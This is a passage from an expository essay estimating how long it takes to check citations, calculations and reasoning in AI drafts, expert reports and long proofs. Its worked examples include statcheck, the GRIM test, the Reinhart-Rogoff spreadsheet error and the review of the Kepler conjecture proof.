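The argument rests on two premises. First, AI systems have no grasp of whether a statement is true and do not show how they reached it. Second, lawyers must stand by the accuracy of whatever they submit, which Yuvaraj takes to mean that they must verify AI output exhaustively. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) calls the paradox a hypothesis and cites in support a study in which AI tools built for law firms produced false information between 17% and 33% of the time.

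*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, replies that AI adds no new duty because lawyers have always checked drafts, including memos from junior colleagues and reports from experts. It argues that editing a mediocre first draft is faster than starting from nothing, even with the checking included. It also claims that many litigators never read the cases they cite and rely on summaries or on citations copied from old templates. Finally, it objects that Yuvaraj offers no timings to show that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways.

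One reader replied in a comment that this needs no data. A lawyer who looks for a case that does not exist may take a long time to be sure it isn't there. Textbooks and case databases don't create that problem.

The reader is right about the existence check, though software can do much of it. The content check matters more to the dispute. A lawyer who finds cases by traditional research reads them along the way, so much of the checking is done by the time the draft is finished. With an AI draft, the lawyer still has to do all that reading. AI saves little reading for a lawyer who copied citations from a template and never opened the cases, and Slaw's complaint about such lawyers amounts to saying that they weren't checking before either.

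Whether an AI draft saves time overall depends on how long each citation takes to check. Suppose a brief with 20 cases takes 10 hours to research and write, and an AI draft cuts this to 2 hours, saving 8. At 15 minutes a case, checking takes 5 hours, so the lawyer still saves 3. At 24 minutes a case, checking takes all 8. Neither Yuvaraj nor Slaw reports a measured checking time, so the paradox could hold for a brief full of unfamiliar cases and fail for a routine letter.

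### What it costs to have a machine check

If checking takes people too long, an obvious answer is to have an AI system do it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of writing a false article with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. They had seven language models write false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, using seven ways of prompting. The models made 5,880 attempts in all, some at pure fabrications and others at distorted versions of real reports. The fact-checker was a language model that could search the web.

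On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio was 3.6 for the most expensive writer, and 147 and 169 for the two cheapest.

The larger ratios mostly reflect how cheap the writing was. The average cost of a check ranged only from about 15 to 22 cents across the models that wrote the articles, while the cost of writing ranged from 0.13 to 4.34 cents. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost, so cheaper searches would reduce it. Checking was still cheap, since 1,000 checks would cost less than $180. The ratio hardly matters to a newspaper checking one article, but it matters to a platform or journal that has to deal with whatever arrives, because anyone can flood it for a fraction of what the checking costs.

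The 18-cent check is also incomplete. The agent could search only the public web, so it could not settle claims that needed an expert or restricted data. Many fabricated articles combined real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with nonexistent experts, much like the references that mix real and false details. Some distorted reports were so close to the original that a checker would have to compare the two directly. Huang and colleagues studied news articles, not expert reports with 80 references, so the ratios do not directly apply to such reports.

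### How long one citation takes

Neither medical meta-analysis reports how many minutes a citation takes to check, so any working figure is an assumption. Baethge and Jergas say that double-checking is often straightforward, which suggests that a typical content check takes minutes rather than hours. Checking takes longer if the checker has to read the whole source. At 238 words a minute, reading a 6,000-word paper once takes about 25 minutes.

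A reasonable assumption is that the existence check takes 1 minute and the content check takes 9. The support check adds little time for most citations, because the checker can judge the source while reading it. If one citation in ten needs another 50 minutes of reading around the subject, the support check averages 5 minutes and all three checks average 15 minutes per citation.

| Check | Assumed average per citation | Time for 80 citations |
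|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | 1 minute | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Does it say what the text claims? | 9 minutes | 12 hours |
| Does it support the point? | 5 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| All three | 15 minutes | 20 hours |

Checking the citations in the invented report would then take about 29 times as long as reading it, and twice as long as checking its 60 steps of reasoning at 10 minutes each. A checker who knows the literature might average 5 minutes a citation and finish in under 7 hours. A checker who has to request papers from a library and read them in full might average 30 minutes and need 40 hours.

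On these assumptions, software that perfectly checks whether each reference exists saves 80 minutes out of 20 hours, or about 7% of the work. Conferences that now screen for invented references have automated the quickest of the three checks.

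## Checking the calculations

The remaining 20 items in the invented expert report are calculations, numbers the author worked out from other numbers, such as percentages, averages, forecasts and the results of statistical tests. Two people who use the same inputs and method should get the same answer, though they may disagree about whether a source supports a point. Whether a checker can redo a calculation depends on what the author has published.

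### Looking, testing and recomputing

A reader who only looks at a number compares it with what seems usual. This takes seconds. In the drug trial, it would catch a reduction of 310% but not the swapped digits in the 31%.

A checker can also test whether a number is possible, given the other numbers on the page. Suppose a report states that 31% of the 12 trial patients over 75 went into hospital. That cannot be right, because 3 patients out of 12 is 25% and 4 out of 12 is 33%. The test doesn't show whether the percentage or the 12 is wrong.

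Recomputing a number means working it out again from its inputs. If two groups of equal size had 61 and 42 admissions, the reduction is 19 out of 61, or 31%, which a checker can confirm with a calculator. But the 61 and 42 came from hospital records, and recomputing them requires those records and the rule for what counted as an admission.

| What the checker does | What it needs | What it misses |
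|---|---|---|
| Looks at the number | Some sense of what is usual | Wrong numbers of a plausible size |
| Tests whether it is possible | Other printed numbers that limit what it can be | Wrong numbers that are consistent with each other |
| Recomputes it from printed inputs | The inputs and the method | Errors in the inputs |
| Recomputes it from the original data | The data, the method and often the code | Errors in collecting the data |

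Even a full recomputation can repeat the author's mistake if the checker uses the same unsuitable method or simply runs the author's code again.

### Tests that need only the printed page

Psychologists have automated one test of whether a reported p-value is consistent with the numbers printed beside it. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A paper might report "t(28) = 2.00, p = .04". The 2.00 is the test statistic, which measures how far the result is from no effect, and the 28 depends on the sample size. Together they determine the p-value, which is 0.055 for a standard two-sided test. The reported p-value is therefore inconsistent with the other two numbers, and the correct one would make the result non-significant.

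A program called statcheck finds statistical test results in an article, recalculates each p-value from its test statistic and flags those that do not match. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on eight major psychology journals and extracted about 258,000 p-values from 16,695 articles. About 9.7% of the p-values were inconsistent with their test statistics, and 1.4% were wrong in a way that could change whether the result was significant. Half of the articles had at least one inconsistency, and about one in eight had at least one of the serious kind.

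The serious errors were more common among results reported as significant. This could mean authors are less likely to double-check a mistake that helps them, though statcheck can't show why an error happened. It also can't read results in an unusual format, and a p-value that matches its test statistic may still come from the wrong data.

The GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", does something similar for averages. Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced it in *The GRIM Test*. It works when each answer is a whole number, as when people rate their mood from 1 to 7. The total must then be a whole number too, which limits what the average can be.

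Suppose a paper reports an average rating of 4.19 from 24 people, who each gave a whole-number rating. Multiplying 4.19 by 24 gives 100.56, but the total must be a whole number. A total of 100 gives an average of 4.17, and 101 gives 4.21, so either the reported average or the number of people is wrong. Perhaps some people skipped the question and the author did not mention it.

With 24 people, only 24 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so a random misprint in the decimals would pass the test about a quarter of the time. With 100 people or more, every average to two decimal places is possible and the test can't detect errors. The same happens when 24 people answer five questions each and the author averages all 120 answers.

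Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained more than one. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine, all of which contained at least one reporting error. This is good evidence that the test finds real errors, although authors with worse errors may have been less willing to share their data.

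The rate per calculation is the most useful of these figures for the invented report. If all 20 of its calculations were p-values with the error rates that Nuijten and colleagues found, about two would be inconsistent, and about one such report in four would contain an error that could affect significance. Software can find these errors in seconds, but a report may contain few numbers the software can test.

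### Recomputing a published result

In *(Errors in statistical tests)³*, Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman (2008) discuss a calculation error in a paper about such errors. García-Berthou and Alcaraz had examined 181 p-values published in *Nature* and suspected that some final digits were too common. Their test of this gave a p-value of 0.043. Jeng later noticed that they had used a test for continuous quantities, although a final digit can take only ten values, and recalculated the p-value as 0.086.

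Anyone who knows which test to use can repeat Jeng's calculation from the ten counts in a few minutes. If every digit were equally likely, each would appear about 18.1 times among 181 p-values. The digit 0 appeared 10 times, so the checker subtracts 18.1 from 10, squares the difference and divides by 18.1, which gives 3.6. Doing this for all ten digits and adding the results gives 15.2, which a standard statistical table or a line of code converts into a p-value of 0.086.

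The reviewers of the original paper had missed the error. Phillips and colleagues point out that Jeng could find it only because the analysis was simple and the authors had published their data. They write that peer reviewers seldom have the data or the code, and would not realistically have time to use them.

The corrected number did not settle the question either. When Phillips and colleagues added 190 more p-values from *Nature*, the final digits were uneven (p < 0.001). But another statistician, Senn, had pointed out that final digits would be uneven even if nobody made mistakes. The most important flaw was therefore in the reasoning, which assumed that error-free digits would be evenly spread, and recalculation would not have exposed it.

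In *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (2018), Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues tried to reproduce 1,324 numbers from 35 articles in the journal *Cognition* that came with usable data. In the end, 64 numbers, or about 5%, differed from the published ones by more than 10%. They could reproduce every number they tried in 22 of the articles, but for 11 of those they needed help from the authors. They saw no clear sign that the errors seriously affected the articles' conclusions. Checking takes longer when the description of an analysis leaves out choices that the checker has to guess or ask about, as it often does.

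### Errors inside a spreadsheet

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) that advanced economies whose public debt exceeded 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians cited the paper in arguments for cutting public spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the figures from public data, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it.

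One formula should have averaged rows 30 to 49 but stopped at row 44, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Readers of the paper saw only the average, −0.1%, which looked as plausible as the correct number. Rereading the paper would not have revealed the error, but anyone who clicked on the cell in the spreadsheet could have seen which rows it covered.

Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, calculated an average of 2.2% growth instead. The spreadsheet error explained only 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from leaving out some years for some countries and from giving each country equal weight. One year in which New Zealand's economy shrank by 7.6% counted as much as 19 years of British growth. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting. Recomputing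 the average can show how much the weighting matters but not which weighting is better.

A checker who has the spreadsheet may still miss errors in it. In Raymond Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), students inspected a spreadsheet with planted errors. Those working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. In an earlier experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, accountants and business students missed nearly half of the planted errors.

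If Panko's students had each missed 37% of errors at random, three together should have found about 95%, because the chance of all three missing a given error would be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or 5%. The groups found fewer, which suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to find. Adding reviewers therefore helps less than it would if they missed errors at random.

Unlike ordinary reviewers, these inspectors could see every formula, and their only task was to look for errors. A reviewer who receives the invented report as a printed document sees no formulas and so has almost no chance of noticing a wrong row range.

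### When checking is cheaper than computing

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a more surprising example involving matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The ordinary method for multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, 1,000 for each of the million entries in the answer.

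Call the two matrices A and B, and the claimed answer C. Freivalds's check goes as follows.

1. Make a column of 1,000 numbers, choosing 0 or 1 at random for each.
2. Multiply B by this column, which gives a new column, and multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by the original random column.
4. Compare the two final columns. If they differ, C is wrong.

The check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each takes a million multiplications, so the total is about 3 million. The two columns always match if C is correct and differ at least half the time if C is wrong.

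Suppose C has a single wrong entry, in its second column. That entry affects the result only if the second number in the random column is 1, which happens half the time. When C has several wrong entries, their effects can cancel out. But each wrong entry is multiplied by one random number, and whatever the other random numbers are, at least one of that number's two possible values leaves a difference. The check therefore still catches the error at least half the time.

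Each new random column gives another chance to catch a wrong answer. Ten checks have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing it and take about 30 million multiplications, 3% of the billion needed to compute the answer. Twenty checks take 6% and have at most a one in a million chance of missing a wrong answer.

Faster ways to multiply matrices narrow this gap. Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות* describes the first of these methods, which Volker Strassen found in 1969. It also describes OpenAI's claim in November 2026 to have proved that no method can beat its own latest one in the model of computation it studied. Strassen's method needs about 280 million multiplications for matrices of about this size, still around nine times as many as ten checks need.

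Few calculations in an expert report have a shortcut like this. Freivalds's check also requires all three matrices in full, and it tests only the multiplication, so repeating it won't catch a wrong number that the author typed into A before multiplying.

### A calculation that outsiders cannot check

On 20 November 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They claim that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time with no outside force. Mathematicians call this a blowup, and OpenAI's proof from September 2026 showed one only with an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released a file of numerical data needed to check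 a key step, though they promise in the paper to release it.

A talk Buckmaster gave in July helps explain what such a file is for. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon, describes proofs that start from a very precise approximate solution found by computer. Computers round numbers, so an approximate solution alone is not a proof. The mathematicians therefore use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. One third might become the range 0.333 to 0.334, and tripling it gives 0.999 to 1.002. If the final ranges are narrow enough, they can show that an exact solution exists.

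Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported that the missing file contains a numerical profile whose existence the rest of the proof assumes. The authors also published about 600,000 lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, but that code assumes the profile too. They had not published their separate interval-arithmetic check either.

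The paper does include a cryptographic hash of the profile, a short code computed from the file. When the file is published, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that it is the same file. The hash alone doesn't show whether the profile does what the proof needs.

Outsiders can still check the argument that a blowup follows if the profile exists. They could also search for a profile of their own, but that would be new research rather than a check of this one. They could not check the whole result from the published material alone, even with unlimited time, so the paper has no checking ratio yet.

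The latest report, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, covers events up to 24 November and says that the project's online repository still listed the numerical certificate as unreleased. Other mathematicians had already begun to cite the paper. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026) cites it with a link to the repository. A reader who followed that link could confirm that the paper exists but could not check whether its main calculation is right.

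### How long one calculation takes

None of these studies gives a time per calculation that applies to expert reports, so the figures here are assumptions. Recomputing a percentage or a simple statistical test from printed inputs takes a few minutes, and finding the inputs in the text takes a few more. Rerunning an analysis of the original data takes much longer, because the checker has to obtain the data, understand how the author organised it and work out any choices the report doesn't mention.

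Suppose 15 of the report's 20 calculations use printed numbers and the other five need the original data.

| Kind of calculation | Number | Assumed time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From numbers printed in the report | 15 | 10 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| From original data | 5 | 90 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| All calculations | 20 | 30 minutes on average | 10 hours |

The average depends heavily on how many of the calculations need original data. Checking all 20 would take 3 hours 20 minutes if they all used printed numbers and 30 hours if they all needed original data, not counting time spent waiting for authors to reply.

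Checking the calculations takes 30 minutes each and 10 hours in total, the same as checking the 60 steps of reasoning. The citations take another 20 hours, so checking the whole report takes 40 hours. Reading it takes 42 minutes, so its checking ratio is about 57.

The 40-hour estimate is for a checker who can get everything needed. If the author will not share the data behind two of the calculations, checking takes three hours less, but nobody outside the author's team can check those two results.

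## How checking time grows with length

If the invented expert report were five times as long, reading it would take about five times as long. Checking it would take at least five times as long, and possibly far longer if the reviewer can't check each item separately.

### Checking items one at a time

Reading time in minutes is the number of words divided by 238. If the reviewer checks every item separately, the checking time in minutes is:

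Checking time = 10 × steps + 15 × citations + 30 × calculations

For the invented report, this gives a checking time of 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours. A report of the same kind with twice as many words has about twice as many items to check, so reading time and checking time both double and the checking ratio stays at 57. The reviewer checks about 4 words a minute, whatever the report's length.

The unit times are partly guesswork, so the table shows the ratio when one of them is half or double the assumed value.

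| Assumption | Ratio if halved | Ratio if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes a step | 50 | 71 |
| 15 minutes a citation | 43 | 86 |
| 30 minutes a calculation | 50 | 71 |
| All three unit times | 29 | 114 |
| Reading speed of 238 words a minute | 29 | 114 |

The time per citation affects the total most because citations take up half of the 40 hours. Halving the number of citations would save as much time as halving the time spent on each.

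A checker who knows the field well might need 2 minutes a step, 5 a citation and 10 a calculation. At that rate, checking the text takes 12 hours, or 17 times the reading time, which is less than an hour. At 16 minutes a step, 30 a citation and 90 a calculation, checking takes 86 hours, or 123 times the reading time.

### Checking items against each other

Some errors are mismatches between passages. Suppose a report defines "older patients" on page 3 as those over 65, and on page 30 applies a result about older patients to people over 75. Each passage may be correct by itself, so a checker can find the error only by comparing the two.

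With 60 steps, there are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs to compare. In general, *n* steps make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The next table is based on one minute per comparison. Its last column is for a text that shows which earlier steps each step depends on, three on average, and a reviewer who compares each step only with those.

| Words | Reading | Items checked separately | All pairs of steps | Marked links only |
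|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 40 hours | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 20,000 | 1 hour 24 minutes | 80 hours | 119 hours | 6 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 400 hours | 2,995 hours | 30 hours |

Beyond about 13,500 words, comparing all the pairs would take longer than checking all the items separately. This is another reason to use Lamport's structured proofs and Ma's blueprints, which record the links between steps. But two steps can contradict each other without either depending on the other, so following the links won't catch every contradiction. Even comparing every pair would miss some. A report might claim that drug A costs more than drug B, B more than C, and C more than A. Any two of these claims are compatible, but all three are not. Checking every group of three would catch this, but sixty steps make 34,220 such groups.

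Reviewers rely on remembering page 3 when they reach page 30, rather than comparing thousands of pairs of statements one by one. Their memory becomes less reliable as the text gets longer.

René Descartes tried to solve the problem of checking long arguments in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished treatise that scholars widely believe he wrote in the 1620s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method*. In Rule VII, he imagines somebody who has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but who cannot tell how A relates to E without remembering all four relations. Descartes advises running through the chain repeatedly, until the mind passes from the first link to the last so quickly that it leaves hardly anything to memory. He warns that people who hurry skip links, and that a single oversight destroys the certainty of the conclusion.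 In Rule XI, he recommends the same exercise and adds that it teaches people which relations are basic and which depend on others.

Going through an argument repeatedly is good for understanding it but less useful for checking it, because a reader who accepted a false link the first time will probably accept it faster the tenth time.

Descartes's other remedy in Rule VII is more useful to a reviewer. He recommends an orderly enumeration, sorting the material so that nothing escapes notice and nobody goes over the same point twice. A reviewer could sort the 60 steps by the definition or assumption they use. If the steps fall into ten groups of six, the reviewer compares the 150 pairs within groups instead of all 1,770.

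He also thought that seeing how each link joins the next is enough to justify claiming that the first link connects to the last, even if nobody can take in the whole chain at a glance. If he was right, checking one step at a time is enough, provided the reviewer judges every link correctly.

### How errors add up

If each step has a 1% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, a two-step argument has a 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, chance of having no flaws. With 60 steps, that chance falls to 0.99^60, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one flaw. With 600 steps, the chance of at least one flaw is about 99.8%.

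*Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) gives a similar calculation for a more careful author. If the author makes an average of one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error.

A longer argument needs more checking per step to reach the same reliability. Suppose 1% of steps are flawed, and each round of checking catches 80% of the remaining flaws, which the author corrects. The rate of flawed steps falls to 0.2% after one round, 0.04% after two and 0.008% after three.

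| Rounds of checking | Chance of a flaw in 60 steps | Chance of a flaw in 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 99.8% |
| One | 11% | 70% |
| Two | 2.4% | 21% |
| Three | 0.5% | 4.7% |

To get the chance of a remaining flaw below 5%, the short argument needs two rounds of checking and the long one needs three. That is 120 step checks for the short argument and 1,800 for the long one, so ten times the length takes 15 times the work. The 80% catch rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that each round misses flaws at random. Panko's spreadsheet inspectors tended to miss the same errors, so later rounds would probably catch less than 80%.

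### Hume on long calculations

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that even arithmetic gives only probability, because its rules are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. An accountant's skill makes it probable to some degree that a total is right, depending on the accountant's experience and the length of the account. Merchants therefore don't rely on that skill alone. They also structure their accounts to give extra security, presumably a reference to double-entry bookkeeping, where the two sides have to balance.

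Hume anticipated the reply that short sums are certain. He imagined shortening a long addition little by little until only two numbers remained, and argued that there is no point at which probability turns into certainty. He added that if every single addition were certain, the total would be too, since it is made up only of those additions. He concluded that no proposition about numbers is much more secure than a long sum.

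This agrees with the calculation above. Few people would doubt a single addition with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, but a column of 1,000 such additions has a nearly 10% chance of containing an error. Hume also wrote that a mathematician becomes surer of a proof each time he goes over it, surer still when his friends approve it, and surest when the learned world does.

Hume then drew a further conclusion that doesn't follow. Once we judge that a sum is probably right, he argued, we should ask how reliable that judgement is. The answer is also only probable, so we should doubt it too, and so on without end. He claimed that each new doubt reduces the original confidence, and that no finite quantity can survive an infinite number of reductions.

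One reply to Hume is that confidence can survive endless doubts if the reductions shrink fast enough. Suppose the first doubt leaves 90% of the confidence, the next leaves 99% of what remains, the next 99.9%, and so on. The product 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … never falls below 0.89, however many doubts follow. Hume would need a reason to think the reductions don't shrink like this, and he offers none.

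New doubts also may not have to lower confidence. Someone who thinks a sum is 90% likely to be right, and then wonders whether the probability should be 85% or 95%, has no reason to change the estimate if both seem equally likely.

Hume did not accept total doubt. He thought that nature forces people to judge, just as it forces them to breathe, and that after the first few doubts the reasoning becomes too strained to affect belief. *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* notes that he presented the sceptical argument only to support his theory that causal reasoning rests on custom. The replies do not affect his point about merchants, because a longer account gives more chances for a mistake whether or not the doubts about doubts end.

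### Flaws that cluster and flaws that do no harm

The 45% figure depends on flaws being independent, and often they aren't. An author who misunderstands a statistical concept will probably misuse it throughout the report but get the rest right. If the 60 steps form 12 blocks of five, and each block independently has a 1% chance of being entirely flawed and is otherwise sound, the average rate of flawed steps is still 1%, but the chance of at least one flaw falls from 45% to 11%. The flaws are also easier to find, because checking any step in a flawed block reveals the problem.

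The calculation also assumes that every step of an argument has to hold, but many arguments support their conclusion in more than one way. If three separate arguments support the same conclusion, and each has a 45% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance that all three fail is about 9%. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* argues that this is how mathematicians can be confident in long proofs. Each path from the premises to the conclusion gets weaker as it gets longer, but the number of paths can grow fast enough to make up for it.

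*Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) reaches a similar result with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Each additional accepted line of proof raises the probability that a claim is true, as long as people are more likely to accept that line when the claim is true than when it is false. The benefit disappears if all the lines rely on the same false lemma, so checking a step that several lines share is more useful than checking one that only a single line uses.

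AI-written proofs break the assumption of a steady error rate in another way. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that incorrect proofs by language models often fail because of trivial logical errors. When the researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 one such step that it had written, the model rejected the step and rated the error as trivial, 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A reviewer who assumes the easy-looking steps are correct and skips them may therefore miss the flaw in an AI-written proof.

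Many flaws do no harm. A step may be false but unused, or the author may be able to repair it in a sentence. If each step has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and only one flaw in ten is fatal, the chance of a fatal flaw is about 6% in 60 steps and 45% in 600. But to find out whether a flaw is harmless, a reviewer has to trace everything that depends on it, which takes time in a long text.

### The pace of software inspection

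Software engineers have recorded their checking times more systematically than people in most other professions. Wiegers (1995), in *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, credits Michael Fagan with developing formal inspection at IBM in the mid-1970s and refers to a 1993 book by Tom Gilb and Dorothy Graham for a full account. In an inspection, the programmer's colleagues first study the code alone and then meet to go through it together, solely to find defects.

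The University of Washington lecture slide *Inspection rate* gives typical speeds of 500 statements an hour in a first overview, 125 an hour when inspectors prepare alone, and 90 to 125 an hour in the meeting. Inspecting 500 statements can take 40 person-hours, or nearly 5 minutes of labour per statement, which is consistent with a team of four each spending 9 to 10½ hours. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2010) give 20 person-hours for each inspection of 300 to 350 lines, or about 4 minutes a line, not counting the time to set up the inspection and fix the defects.

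On these figures, labour grows in proportion to the amount of code. The Washington slide estimates 40 person-years for a million lines. But the rate can stay steady because teams inspect code in small pieces, and a team inspecting 300 lines can easily miss a conflict with code it never sees.

Fagan's claims and those of Gilb and Graham for the share of defects that inspections detect range from 50% to 90%. All three promoted inspections, so they are not neutral judges, and the range is too wide to help a manager much with planning.

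Independent data on pace are more mixed. Shull and Seaman's *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (2008) draws on records of 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects. NASA recommends a range for the number of pages a team covers per meeting hour. Teams found an average of 13.8 defects in the 138 inspections that kept to this range and 6.5 in the 489 that did not. Teams that kept to the range also found more defects per page, but they spent more effort and found fewer defects per hour of work.

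The advantage came from the older data. Among inspections from 1995 onwards, those within the recommended range found 4.4 defects and the others 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 23 of the newer inspections kept to the range, so the comparison is weak. Teams were also not randomly assigned a pace, and they may have slowed down for code they already distrusted.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, ran an experiment that varied team size and the number and order of sessions. These changes did not significantly affect how many defects people found, and much of the variation between inspections remained unexplained. Overall, slower inspection probably finds more defects per page, with diminishing returns, and other factors seem to matter at least as much as the schedule.

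### The Kepler conjecture

One of the best-documented attempts to check a very long argument concerns a proof about sphere packing. In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The mathematicians Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

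Their proof divides space into pieces around the balls, which reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its neighbours. It then represents each arrangement of neighbours as a network of points and lines. One computer program lists the roughly 5,000 networks that could belong to a counterexample. A second program rules them out by solving about 100,000 linear programs (optimisation problems with simple constraints). A third uses interval arithmetic (calculating with ranges of numbers) to prove nearly a thousand inequalities.

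*The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) gives the length of the full proof as 300 pages of text plus the three programs. Hales's code ran to over 50,000 lines. Ferguson's separate code, which repeated many of the calculations, ran to 137,000 lines, including a lot of copied code. At the University of Maryland's rate, inspecting Hales's code would take about 3,100 person-hours, and inspecting both sets of code about 11,500, or nearly six years of full-time work for one person.

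The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, instead of the usual one to three, to the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Gábor Fejes Tóth led the panel. According to the journal's editors, quoted in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The referees reconstructed the reasoning, studied the logic behind the programs and tested particular claims, but they did not inspect all the code. Every claim they tested was essentially correct.

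Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify it. The editor told Hales that they never would, because they had run out of energy. According to a Cambridge University Press blog post, they had checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but had no time or energy to check the rest.

The 99% was the panel's judgement rather than a calculated figure. The panel did not check everything. One known gap is the program that lists the networks, which has more than 2,000 lines. Hales and colleagues write in the 2009 revision that the referees took only a passing glance at it. How much confidence a partial check justifies is a sampling question, but the referees also had reason to think that the parts they had not checked resembled the parts they had.

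At the unit times for the invented report, checking a text of 100,000 words would take about 400 hours, or around a week for each of twelve people. This review took longer because of the programs, the difficulty of the mathematics and the way the proof was organised. The published proof referred to calculations by labels such as "CALC-821707685", and a reader who searched for that one on the project's website would not find it. The code also changed the computer's rounding mode, a setting that affects every later calculation, at least 400 times. A reviewer could not check one line in isolation, because its result might depend on a setting from thousands of lines earlier.

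The mathematician Robert Connelly suggested in *The Proof Is in the Packing*, in *American Scientist*, that checking such a proof might be more like repeating an experiment than reading it line by line. The *Annals* took a similar view in its policy on computer-assisted proofs, warning that the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

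Frustrated by the delay, Hales started a project in 2003 to write a formal proof that a computer could check. The team finished in 2014. Hales estimates that the proof took 20 work-years and runs to about half a million lines. A laptop could check the main part in about five hours, but checking the inequalities took around 5,000 hours of processor time. A group at Radboud University repeated that calculation and got identical results.

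The formal proof gives a rough test of the referees' verdict. They were right about the conclusion, but the proof they had read contained a gap in the part called the main estimate. The team found the gap while preparing a more detailed version of the text, and needed a substantial new argument to fix it. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, call an error in the main estimate, apparently the same one, the most significant they found. They also corrected hundreds of small errors.

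One of the errors was a bug in the program that lists the networks. The original calculation never ran the faulty code, so its list was complete. After the team changed the definitions for the new version of the proof, the bug caused an early draft to miss two networks, either of which might have contained a counterexample.

Twenty work-years is about 40,000 hours. Even if reading the 300 pages took an hour a page, the formal proof took over 130 times as long. This ratio overstates the time needed for checking, because the team also redesigned the argument and built much of the mathematical library it needed. In the 2015 account, Hales and colleagues point out that they rewrote so much that they cannot claim to have verified the original proof.

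The computer did not check everything either. The team used two proof assistants (programs that check formal proofs), and someone had to translate one statement from the first to the second by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

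## How checking time grows with difficulty

A longer text has more items to check, and a harder text takes longer per item. The working times per item apply to a checker who knows the field and a reasonably clear text. Otherwise, a single step can take days.

### What makes an item hard to check

Steps are harder to check in some subjects than in others. In an undergraduate exercise, the justification for a step is often one familiar fact. In research mathematics, it may be a theorem with six conditions, and the checker has to confirm that all of them hold. In medicine, the evidence needed to settle a step may not exist yet, as when a report infers from a five-year trial that a drug is safe for twenty years.

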